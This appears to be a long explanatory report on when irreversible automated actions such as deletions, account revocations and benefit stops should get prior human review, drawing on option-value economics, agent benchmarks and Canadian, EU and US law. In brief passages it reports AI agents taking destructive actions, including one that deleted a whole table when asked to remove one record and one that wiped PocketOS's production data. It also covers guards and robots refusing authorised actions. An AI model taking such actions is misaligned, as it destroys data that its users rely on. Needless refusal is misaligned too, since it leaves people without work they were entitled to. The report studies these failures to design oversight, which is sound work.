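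Deleting a hijacked account harms the person the suspension was meant to protect. Rodney had already lost control of her accounts to the hackers, and deletion would have meant losing them entirely. It could also have destroyed the login records that might show who posted the material.

Deletion may also destroy evidence against real offenders. The Oversight Board wants platforms to share good practice on preserving evidence of violent threats. In the journalist's case, a permanent ban was enough to stop the man from threatening her through that account, and the board's reasons for upholding the ban did not depend on erasing his data.

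Platforms have separate reasons to delete a banned account eventually. Storage costs money, and an intruder can steal whatever the platform keeps, as the Free Mobile case suggests. Both reasons also apply to any old account, and Google waits two years before it deletes an inactive one. Neither is a reason to give a person who has just lost an appeal less time than someone who has stopped logging in. A platform can suspend the account first, erase it much later, and have a human check the accusation in between.

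## The argument from irreversibility to stricter oversight

Deleting the only copy of an archive seems to call for more care than an action that somebody can undo. The usual argument for *prior review*, a human check before an action takes effect, has four premises:

1. Automated systems will sometimes make mistakes.
2. Nobody can correct an irreversible mistake when better information arrives.
3. Waiting keeps the choice open, since a system that has not yet deleted a file can still delete it tomorrow.
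4. Review catches enough mistakes to justify its cost.

If all four premises are true of an action, a human should review it first. Reversible actions need less prior review because someone can correct mistakes afterwards. The argument can lead to the wrong conclusion when a premise is false, and the premise about waiting is often false for revoked access.

### Agents that act when they should ask

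The case for review depends on how often automated systems make mistakes. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten AI models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. A model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students judged the same scenarios. Depending on the model, it acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have acted.

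Pochampally designed the scenarios to test the boundary between acting and asking, and the students were unanimous on only 79 of them, so these figures are not error rates for everyday work. To find out how often its own system is wrong, an organisation has to check a sample of that system's decisions.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the usual tests encourage agents to guess, because many give an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number the same score as one that checked. The paper also argues that guesses matter more when agents make them, because a person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's action has effects outside the conversation. It cites a failure that Microsoft's security testers identified, in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the whole table.

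### The value of waiting

In the 1970s, economists developed the case for delaying irreversible decisions about nature. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a virgin redwood forest, as retold in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008). The authorities can either preserve the forest for recreation or open it to loggers. If they preserve it this year, they can still open it to loggers next year, but they cannot preserve it once it has been cut down. Preserving the forest therefore has extra value if the authorities expect to know more by next year. *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) reached a similar result.

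The same reasoning applies to an archive. Suppose a company pays £10,000 a year to store and protect some old contracts. There is a 20% chance of a lawsuit next year in which the contracts would be worth £80,000 to the company, and otherwise they are worthless. The company will know at the start of next year whether anyone is suing.

| Plan | Lawsuit (20%) | No lawsuit (80%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
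| Delete the archive now | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Keep it for both years, whatever happens | +£60,000 | −£20,000 | −£4,000 |
| Keep it this year, then decide | +£60,000 | −£10,000 | +£4,000 |

A company that compares only the first two plans will delete the archive, because keeping it for both years loses £4,000 on average. Waiting is better because the company can then keep the archive if there is a lawsuit and delete it if there isn't. This gains £4,000 over the best plan that commits the company today. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines this gain as the value of waiting.

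Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures something slightly different. He assumes that the company keeps the archive this year, and asks how much better it can do next year if it decides after learning about the lawsuit instead of fixing its decision today. If $K$ is next year's result from keeping the archive and $D$ the result from deleting it, the difference is

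$$E[\max(K, D)] - \max(E[K], E[D])$$

where $E$ means the average over the possible outcomes. In the example, $K$ is £70,000 with a lawsuit and −£10,000 without one, and $D$ is always zero. Deciding with the information gives £14,000 on average. Deciding without it gives £6,000, so the information is worth £8,000. This value can never be negative, because a company that learns something can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on the company being afraid of risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

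The case for waiting depends on the company being able to find out about the lawsuit before it has to decide. If it can't, it would learn nothing by storing the archive for another year and should delete it now. The OECD makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve.

Waiting is also the wrong plan if the company can restore a deleted archive for free. It can delete the archive now, save this year's storage costs and restore the archive if there is a lawsuit, for an expected gain of £14,000. Deleting now is better than waiting even if restoration costs £40,000, and the two plans are equal at £50,000. Sunstein points out that reversibility often depends on how much it costs to undo a change, rather than on whether anyone can undo it.

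In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier shows that the case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A company may discover who uses an old database only when it stops working, but the company can switch it off for a month and see who complains. This teaches the company as much as deletion would and leaves the data intact.

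People seem to follow this logic. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), a laboratory study, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit themselves less today. The value of this flexibility varies a lot. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than valuing the forests properly. In a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, by contrast, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. There is therefore no standard premium an organisation could add to the cost of every deletion.

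### A rule for when to review first

In the lawsuit example, the company learns what it needs just by waiting. An automated system that has picked the wrong file usually stays wrong until somebody looks, so the delay is useful only if a reviewer uses it. A simple rule is to review an action first if

$$p \times d \times W > (1-p) \times k \times t + c$$

- $p$ is the chance that the action is mistaken.
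- $d$ is the share of mistakes that review catches.
- $W$ is the loss from a mistake that remains after any restoration, including losses to people outside the organisation.
- $k$ is the hourly loss from delaying a correct action.
- $t$ is the delay in hours.
- $c$ is the cost of the review itself.

The left side is the expected loss that review would prevent. The right side is the burden of review, including the harm from delaying correct actions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts similar burdens for an agent that needs an answer from a human: a fee for the question, a fee for the answer, and a further charge for every period the task waits.

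Reversibility affects the rule through $W$. If an administrator can restore a deleted file completely before anyone needs it, $W$ is close to zero and review is a waste of time. The three cases below use hypothetical figures.

| | Deleting an archive | Disabling a dismissed administrator | Stopping a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake, $p$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Share caught, $d$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
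| Remaining loss, $W$ | £1,000,000 | £500 | £20,000 |
| Hourly loss from delay, $k$ | £1 | £2,000 | £0.50 |
| Delay in hours, $t$ | 24 | 24 | 240 |
| Cost of review, $c$ | £50 | £50 | £50 |
| **Loss prevented** | **£5,000** | **£2.50** | **£500** |
| **Cost of reviewing first** | **about £74** | **about £47,570** | **about £164** |
| What to do | Review first | Act, then review | Review first |

In the archive case, review would be worth its £74 cost even if the reviewer caught only one mistake in a hundred, or if the system were wrong only once in 5,000 deletions. But if a good backup reduced the loss per mistake from £1,000,000 to £10,000, review would prevent only £50 of loss on average, which is less than it costs.

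With the dismissed administrator, almost all of the cost comes from leaving the account open for a day. A 15-minute review would cost about £545 instead of £47,570, still far more than the £2.50 it would save. The company should disable the account at once and check afterwards whether it had the right person. The rule understates the loss from a slow review because it spreads that loss evenly over the hours, while someone like Muneeb Akhter at Opexus can do most of the damage in the first hour.

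Stopping a benefit is the closest call of the three cases. The agency can restore the payments, but $W$ is still £20,000 because some claimants will have lost their homes by then. The agency loses £12 a day by continuing to pay someone who is no longer entitled, so it can reasonably take ten days over the review. It could take almost 40 before the delay cost more than the review saved. Review has to catch about one mistake in six to be worthwhile, and we need evidence to tell whether human reviewers manage that.

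### Correct actions that a reviewer blocks

The rule does not account for correct actions that a reviewer blocks by mistake. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that this can happen often, at least when software does the checking. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, their guard blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, but only 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable.

To include this cost, an organisation would add $(1-p) \times b \times B$ to the right side, where $b$ is the share of correct actions that reviewers wrongly block and $B$ is the loss from each. Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency wrongly block 10% of correct decisions to stop a payment, and each wrong block costs the agency £5,000 before anyone notices. That raises the cost of review by £475 to £639, more than the £500 loss that review prevents. The agency should then improve its reviews before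 making them compulsory. For the archive, the answer would change only if each wrongly blocked deletion cost about £50,000.

*CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots that use a language model, counts the cost of refusing a command. The robot estimates how likely the command is to be clear, ambiguous or unsafe, among other possibilities. It then executes the command, asks about it or refuses it, depending on which has the lowest expected cost. With the paper's example costs, if the command can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it without asking only when it is more than 18 times as likely to be clear as unsafe. This threshold depends on the costs, which someone has to choose.

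### Delay that does lasting harm

Waiting does not always keep a choice open. In a broad sense it never does. Sunstein notes that time runs in one direction, so someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working loses those working hours for good. But if every action counts as irreversible, irreversibility can't help anyone decide which actions to review.

His more serious objection is that either choice may cause irreversible harm. Climate policy is his main example. If governments wait for better evidence, greenhouse gases that last for centuries build up in the atmosphere. If they act now, they spend money on equipment that they can't recover if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. A country that replaces coal with nuclear power also takes on other lasting risks. A principle of avoiding irreversible harm forbids both courses, so governments still have to compare how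 likely and how large the losses are.

An administrator can restore a suspended account, but nobody can take back the data that a thief copies while the account stays open. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports suspending the account first. For a benefit claimant, it supports waiting, because the agency loses only a small amount of money by waiting, while the claimant may lose a home if payments stop immediately.

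Delaying a deletion also leaves the data exposed to theft, but the risk from a one-day delay rarely justifies skipping a review. In the archive example, each hour of delay costs £1, and that cost would have to exceed £200 before the company should delete without a review.

### Trivial losses and serious ones

A mistake may not matter even if nobody can correct it. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, which a patient loses for good but which needs no special protection. He suggests that irreversibility often makes a serious loss worse without making a trivial one serious.

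*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless recommends a rule under which irreversibility alone is enough to require human approval. An agent must ask a human if its chance of success is too low, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the action costs more than a set budget. The guide gives deleting files as an example of an irreversible action, so a human would have to approve the permanent deletion of every thumbnail. The weighing rule would never require this approval, because $W$ is practically zero for a thumbnail.

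Unnecessary approval requests also make the necessary ones less effective. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex. In the weighing rule, this lowers $d$ for every action, including the deletion of the archive. The paper therefore sorts actions by potential damage as well as reversibility, and lets the software approve low-risk actions itself.

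The opposite mistake is to approve a reversible action with little scrutiny when it can do serious harm, such as locking doctors out of patient files for an hour. The weighing rule avoids this mistake because $W$ includes any harm to patients that remains after an administrator restores access.

Changes to access are particularly hard to place in a single ranking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks agents' actions in twelve classes by reversibility and consequence. Changing permissions is in the eleventh, above paying out money and filing reports with regulators. This makes sense for granting access, since the new holder can read confidential files immediately. But the class also covers revoking access, and a bank that required prior approval for everything in it would leave dismissed administrators logged in until someone approved the revocation.

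A fixed list does have the large advantage that nobody has to estimate anything when the action comes up. The weighing rule needs accurate figures, and the agent should not supply them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production data had assumed the deletion would affect only a test environment. If it had estimated $W$ itself, it would have put the loss near zero and gone ahead.

Pochampally's results also support written rules. All the models chose to act less often when an action was irreversible, with drops ranging from 17 to 63 percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain because many of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways. Three of the models were given an explicit policy, and they followed it almost perfectly. An organisation could use the weighing rule in advance to decide which actions belong on the list, separate granting from revoking, and then let the software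 apply the list.

### Small actions that add up

Assessing each action separately can miss their combined harm. Suppose a program merges duplicate customer records, and a wrong merge costs £5 in staff time to undo. If 1% of merges are wrong and review catches half of them, reviewing one merge saves 2.5 pence on average, so a £50 review isn't worthwhile. But if the program merges 200,000 records a month, its mistakes cost £10,000 over that month.

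The company can apply the rule to the whole batch instead. A reviewer who spends £50 checking a sample might notice that the program confuses parents and children who share a name. Correcting that fault would prevent most of the wrong merges. Sampling works in this case because the mistakes have a common cause, as they did in the deletion of British police records. If each mistake has a different cause, the reviewer can correct only the ones in the sample.

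Mistakes can also build on each other. An agent may file a document under the wrong customer, then use it to update the customer's address, then send a bill there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the share of actions that an agent should take without review:

$$a^* = \frac{c_r - h}{2\beta h}$$

Here $c_r$ is the cost of reviewing one action, $h$ is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The formula applies when $h$ is smaller than $c_r$ and the result is between 0 and 1. If errors didn't spread, the cheapest policy would be to review nothing, because each review would cost more than the expected harm it could prevent. When errors do spread, the formula gives an unreviewed share of 0.78 for the book's example of an agent whose harm per action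 is a third of the review cost, so humans should review about a fifth of its actions. This fraction depends on an assumed value of $\beta$, which would be hard for an organisation to measure.

A series of reversible actions can end in an irreversible loss. Suppose an agent moves a few files to the bin every day, and each move is easy to undo for 30 days. Nobody may notice until an auditor asks for last year's accounts, by which time the recovery window for most of the files has closed.

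### Compensation instead of review

If an organisation can fully make up for a mistake, it may be cheaper to act first and compensate people afterwards. This objection to the premise that nobody can correct an irreversible mistake holds for many small losses. For example, a shop that deletes a customer's discount voucher can issue another one, so it is not worth paying a reviewer to prevent the mistake.

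Compensation is a less convincing answer to irreversible loss when nobody can tell how much would be enough. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier position or if the available remedies are inadequate. He adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is adequate. A platform that has erased the only recordings of a user's late mother can offer £500, but it cannot check whether that makes up for the loss.

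In his earlier paper, Sunstein argues that people value some things, such as an endangered species, a friendship or a child, in a different kind of way from money, though they don't treat every such thing as infinitely valuable. This makes it hard to put a figure on $W$, as the weighing rule requires. An organisation can partly avoid the problem by working out how large $W$ must be for a review to be worth its cost. If a review costs £74 in all, the system is wrong 1% of the time, and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the threshold is about £15,000. The platform then has to decide only whether losing the recordings is at least as bad as losing that sum, which is still a crude comparison but easier than estimating $W$ itself.

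Compensation also comes too late for some people and never reaches others. Someone has to notice the mistake, find the people it harmed and believe their account of what they lost. A deletion may also have removed the evidence for their claim. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval even before actions that someone could compensate for.

Compensation by itself moves the loss from the victim to the organisation without reducing $W$. Only a remedy that prevents further harm reduces $W$, such as an emergency payment that arrives before a claimant's rent is due. But compensation does give the organisation more reason to prevent the mistake. In the benefits example, the agency pays the £164 for review while claimants bear most of the £20,000 loss. Skipping the review may save the agency money if it owes a wrongly refused claimant only the missed payments, but the review is cheaper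 if it must also pay for the lost home.

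## Laws and public rules that weigh reversibility

Public rules can require a human decision, a hearing or a waiting period even when an agency would save money by skipping it. Some are laws that courts can enforce, and others are policies that a government sets for its own departments. The rules also differ in how much their requirements depend on whether someone can undo the action.

| Rule | Status | Role of reversibility |
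|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Policy that binds most federal departments | Adds points to a score that sets the level of oversight |
| EU AI Act, Article 7(2) | Law, postponed to December 2027 or later | One of eleven factors in extending the list of high-risk uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, postponed to December 2027 or later | No separate role; oversight must suit the risk |
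| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Law | None; the right depends on how serious the effect is |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Law | Organisations must be able to restore data, as far as the risk warrants |
| US constitutional right to a hearing | Law, binding on government | One factor in whether the hearing must come first |
| Urgent orders from US federal courts | Law | Necessary but not sufficient: the harm must be likely and irreparable |
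| US rules on removing voters | Law | Congress fixed the delay in advance, so officials don't assess reversibility |

### Canada's four impact levels

A Canadian federal department must assess an automated decision system before using it and assign it one of four impact levels. A 2024 copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases these levels on the likely effects of the system's decisions.

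| Level | Likely effects | Final decision | Approval to operate the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact; often "reversible and brief" | Software may make it | None required |
| II | Moderate impact; likely reversible and short-term | Software may make it | None required |
| III | High impact; can be difficult to reverse, and ongoing | A human must make it | The department's deputy head, its top civil servant |
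| IV | Very high impact; often "irreversible and perpetual" | A human must make it | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The level applies to the whole system. If a department places its benefits software in Level III, a human must make the final decision on every claim, including those where a mistake would be easy to correct.

The 2024 wording is out of date because the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A draft of the changes, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the scale from reversible to irreversible and the human final decision at the top two levels. It also proposed letting humans override the software at the lower two. The final text differs from the draft in at least some respects. For example, the duty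 to consult lawyers is in subsection 6.3.10 of both the 2024 copy and the draft, but a government page of 28 May 2026 places it in 6.3.12.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page confirms that the current system still has four impact levels, that a decision's duration and reversibility affect its level, and that human involvement increases at higher levels. A department that needs the exact duties should use the amended directive rather than either of the 2024 texts.

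The government can amend the directive without a vote in Parliament because it is not a statute. Under the 2024 copy, the Treasury Board can use any measure available under the Financial Administration Act to penalise non-compliance. A department that can't meet a requirement can ask a government review board for an exception, according to the Government of Canada guide to the directive's scope. The directive does not apply to the tax agency.

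### Adding up the points

Officials determine a system's level with a questionnaire. Its 65 risk questions cover six areas:

| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Decision | 8 |
| Impact, including reversibility and duration | 52 |
| Data | 55 |
| **Total** | **169** |

A score of up to 25% of the total gives Level I, 26% to 50% gives Level II, 51% to 75% gives Level III, and anything higher gives Level IV.

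A system that gets the maximum points for impact and none anywhere else would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. Under the 2024 rules, software could make the final decision in that case, even though every answer about the system's impact was the worst possible. A system with no points for impact and the maximum everywhere else would score 117, or 69%, and a human would have to make the final decision.

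Real systems are unlikely to reach either extreme, but the arithmetic shows a weakness in adding the scores together. A low score in one area can offset a high score in another, even though tidy data and simple software don't make a decision easier to reverse. A system with the maximum impact score would need about 77 of the 117 points available in other areas to reach Level IV.

The government could correct this by setting a minimum level. For example, it could place any system whose mistakes are both serious and irreversible in at least Level III, whatever its total. Requiring both conditions would avoid sending trivial losses, such as deleted thumbnails, to a human.

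Safeguards can also lower a system's risk score. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points deducts 15% from the score. A system with 95 risk points (56%) would be in Level III, but the deduction would reduce its score to about 81 (48%). If the level follows the reduced score, as the page implies, the system drops to Level II. Departments earn mitigation points for measures such as consulting people and keeping audit trails, which are useful but do not by themselves restore a lost benefit.

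The page also tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. Officials who have never checked whether they can reverse a decision would therefore record it as easily reversible. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage officials to check.

According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets the points for each question by weighing its importance against the others. In a 2024 copy of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, impact accounted for 42 of 126 points, so a system with full marks for impact and no other points would also be Level II. The older page described reversibility and duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels. The 2026 page describes them as two considerations alongside the system's context and data, which is closer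 to how the scoring works.

A single answer may count for little in an algorithmic impact assessment. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts requests to recalculate unemployment benefits. The department wanted to close old cases in which the model predicted no change. Using an earlier version of the questionnaire, officials rated the effects as reversible and brief. Each of these answers contributed one point to the system's total of 30, which put it in Level I.

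When the form asked them to justify these ratings, the officials described the backlog of cases rather than how a claimant could get a mistake corrected. They said the worst mistake would be closing the case of someone who is due a higher benefit. Staff check random cases and recalculate any claim if the claimant asks about it. But claimants who don't know they are being underpaid have no reason to ask, so a mistake that is easy to reverse may still last for years.

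### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems it classes as high-risk more strictly than any others it permits. Annex III, one of its lists of high-risk systems, includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. It doesn't include social media bans or the deletion of a company's database. The Act also generally excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it covers fewer scheduled deletion programs than the Canadian directive could.

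Article 7 allows the European Commission to add uses to this list if they fall within the areas already listed and pose at least as great a risk as the existing entries. Article 7(2) gives the Commission eleven factors to consider, including how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

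Because of that exclusion, if a hospital's system locks doctors out of patient files and a patient is injured, the Commission can't treat the lockout as easily reversible just because an administrator can end it in seconds. Under the Act, the Commission also considers whether existing law offers effective remedies, but the right to claim damages doesn't count as one, since compensation may be a poor substitute for preventing the harm.

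Reversibility has no fixed weight among the eleven factors. The Commission considers it only when deciding which uses to add to the list, so a company whose system is already listed can't avoid its duties by proving that its decisions are reversible.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article doesn't generally require a human to approve each action first. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The ability to reverse an output is of little use once a system has deleted the only copy of a file, so the provider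 of a system that can do this may need to build in a check before deletion.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Steptoe says the changes postpone Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, so people whose benefits depend on such systems will get these protections 16 months later than originally planned.

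### Automated decisions and lost data under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule goes back to a 1995 EU directive (Future of Privacy Forum, 2022).

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't require this to happen before the decision takes effect, so a company relying on one of these exceptions may be able to suspend an account at once and offer human review later.

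In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the judges considered their role little more than symbolic. The drivers had lost access to their work, so the effect was serious enough for Article 22 to apply even though Uber could have reactivated the accounts.

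The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its checklist, EDPS (2026), recommends more formal and fail-safe human oversight processes when people's rights are at high risk, and accepts lighter ones when the risk is lower. The checklist is guidance on complying with the law and creates no new legal duty.

Article 32 deals with data loss more directly. It requires organisations to protect personal data with measures that suit the risk, taking into account cost and available technology. Where appropriate, these include the ability to restore data promptly after a technical incident and regular tests of whether the measures work. A dental practice that keeps only three nightly backups and never tests them would have trouble showing that it meets this standard.

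The GDPR also treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a data breach, even if no outsider has seen the data. The practice would normally have to notify the authorities within 72 hours of discovering the loss, unless the loss was unlikely to put patients at risk. It can't keep every copy forever to be safe, because people sometimes have a right to have their data erased.

### A hearing before or after payments stop

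The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York welfare recipients argued that this gave them a right to a hearing before officials stopped their payments. New York already let recipients object in writing before the payments stopped and offered a full hearing afterwards. Anyone who won that hearing received all the missed payments.

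The Supreme Court ruled that officials had to let welfare recipients appear in person, present evidence and question witnesses before stopping their payments. A hearing afterward was not enough, because recipients depended on the money for food and rent, and an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting.

Six years later, the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had stopped George Eldridge's payments after reviewing medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire. The Court allowed them to stop payments before holding a hearing, although the wait for a final decision could exceed a year. It noted that claimants who won would receive all the payments they had missed.

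Back pay can't explain the difference, because New York's welfare recipients could get it too. The Court put more weight on the fact that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, so a disabled worker might have other income or be able to claim welfare in the meantime. It also thought that officials could assess medical reports on paper more reliably than they could settle disputes about a welfare recipient's conduct.

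Justice Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, dissented. He pointed out that after the payments stopped, Eldridge lost his home to foreclosure and creditors repossessed the family's furniture. The Court's assumption about disabled workers in general did not fit this family, and back pay could restore the benefits without recovering the home.

*Mathews* set out a test that US courts still use. They weigh three factors: the person's interest; the risk of a mistake and the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. This resembles the weighing rule for prior review. Courts don't need exact figures, but as with that rule, they can reach the wrong answer if they underestimate the loss that remains after a correction.

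Congress later gave disabled workers more protection than the Constitution requires. Since the 1980s, many people have been able to keep their benefits while they appeal a decision to stop them on medical grounds, if they ask promptly. Those who lose may have to repay the money, and the government may not recover all of it, but those who win don't have to go a year without income. The Constitution doesn't require private companies to hold hearings, so a user whom Meta bans can't demand one under *Goldberg*.

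### Irreparable harm and urgent court orders

A lawsuit can take years, and a record or a job may be gone by the time the court rules. A US judge can issue a *preliminary injunction*, an order that requires or forbids an action until the case is decided. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the person asking for one must show four things:

- they will probably win the case;
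- they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardship favours them;
- the order serves the public interest.

Harm is irreparable if a later judgment could not adequately make up for it. The imminent deletion of the only copy of a contract could qualify, but a loss that can be compensated with money usually doesn't. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court refused to keep a dismissed federal employee in her job while she challenged the dismissal. She could receive back pay if she won, and the Court did not consider a temporary loss of income and damage to her reputation enough to justify keeping her in the job.

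A judge will normally refuse the order unless the person asking for it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, however strong the rest of the case is. Even then, the person must meet the other conditions. For example, the foreign students whose SEVIS records officials had ended needed to show more than the danger of having to leave the country.

Judges also have to predict whether a promised remedy will work. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court considered when a court should delay a deportation while an immigrant appeals. It held that deportation is not automatically an irreparable harm, partly because the government had assured the Court that people who won their appeals could return and regain their earlier status. In 2012, government lawyers wrote to the Court that they were not confident the process had worked as consistently as that assurance implied.

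The Court had relied on a means of recovery that was less dependable than it seemed, as a company may rely on a backup it has never tried to restore. A judge could ask how many people had returned after winning their appeals and how long it took, which would be better evidence than the existence of a procedure.

### A delay written into election law

Removing someone from a voter roll prevents them from voting. Officials can restore the name later, but the person cannot recover a vote missed in the meantime. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993, which covers 44 states and the District of Columbia, therefore limits how and when officials can remove voters.

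Election officials who think a voter has moved out of the area generally can't remove the name from the rolls until the voter confirms the move in writing. Without that confirmation, they must send a notice with a reply card, and they can remove the name only if the voter neither replies nor votes through the second federal general election after the notice. These elections take place every two years, so the wait lasts between about two and four years. For example, someone who received a notice on 1 March 2026 could miss the elections of November 2026 and November 2028 before officials removed the name.

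This gives the voter a recovery window before removal. The voter stays registered throughout and can stop the process by voting. A voter who never sees the notice has two more chances to correct the mistake, although someone who rarely votes may miss both. In *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to send these notices to people who had not voted for two years. Like Google's rule on inactive accounts, Ohio's rule used inactivity as a rough sign, but the state could not remove anyone until the second waiting period had ended.

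The Act also requires states to finish any systematic program for removing ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. For the election of 3 November 2026, the last day was 5 August. A systematic program might compare the whole roll with another database and remove the matches. A faulty comparison can affect thousands of people at once, and many may not discover the mistake until they try to vote.

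Officials can still remove individual names during those 90 days if they have investigated the person's case. They can also remove voters who ask to be removed, who have died, or who are disqualified under state law by a criminal conviction or a finding of mental incapacity. The deadline thus applies mainly to bulk removals, where officials are least likely to have examined each case. Some ineligible people stay on the roll longer as a result, but being on the roll doesn't make it legal for them to vote.

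A fixed deadline is easier to apply than a test of reversibility, because an official only has to check the date. People can still dispute which removals count as systematic. In *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that Florida had broken the 90-day rule by using a database to look for non-citizens on its voter roll. The judges reasoned that eligible voters removed shortly before an election would probably be unable to correct the mistake in time.

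Ten years later, Virginia removed about 1,600 people from its voter rolls as suspected non-citizens during the 90 days before a presidential election. The state argued that it was removing people case by case, but a federal judge disagreed and ordered it to restore them. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 30 October 2024, six days before the election, without giving reasons. Citizens removed by mistake could still register on election day and cast a provisional ballot, which officials count after confirming that the voter is eligible.

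## Delays, backups and undo

An organisation can often make a deletion or revocation reversible by hiding a record instead of erasing it, postponing the last step, or keeping a copy that the same mistake can't affect. Each of these safeguards has gaps, so most organisations need more than one.

### Six safeguards and their gaps

If the dental practice's cleanup program only hides a patient's file, a receptionist who notices the file is missing can restore it. This soft deletion protects against any mistake that someone notices in time. It doesn't protect against a disk failure, because the hidden file is on the same disk as the other files. It also doesn't protect against a command that skips the hiding step, like the one that deleted PocketOS's data.

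A *waiting period* postpones permanent deletion for a fixed time. People are more likely to notice a mistake before it ends if the data are already unavailable. In Amazon's key service, for example, nobody can use an encryption key while it is scheduled for deletion. A program that still needs the key fails, and the owner can cancel the deletion.

The big cloud providers' documentation gives these periods:

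| Service | What the customer deletes | Time to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Key Management Service | An encryption key | 7 to 30 days; 30 by default |
| Microsoft Azure Key Vault | A key, password or certificate | 7 to 90 days; 90 by default |
| Google Cloud Storage | A stored file | 7 days by default; the customer can choose up to 90 or turn recovery off |
| Google Cloud | A whole project | 30 days, though some of its contents may go sooner |
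| Microsoft Entra ID | An employee's user account | 30 days |

Amazon's file storage service, S3, has no waiting period by default, so a deleted file is gone unless the customer has turned on versioning, which keeps earlier copies. On other services, customers can shorten some waiting periods or erase data before the period ends, so an administrator should check the account's settings. In Azure Key Vault, an option called purge protection prevents anyone from erasing a deleted key early.

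A backup stored under separate credentials survives when someone misuses the main ones. The safest arrangement is for the backup system to copy from the live database using a read-only credential. The live system then needs no access to the backups, so an agent that takes over its credentials can't delete the backups. Separate credentials don't help if one administrator holds both sets, or if nobody notices a mistaken deletion until the last good backup has expired.

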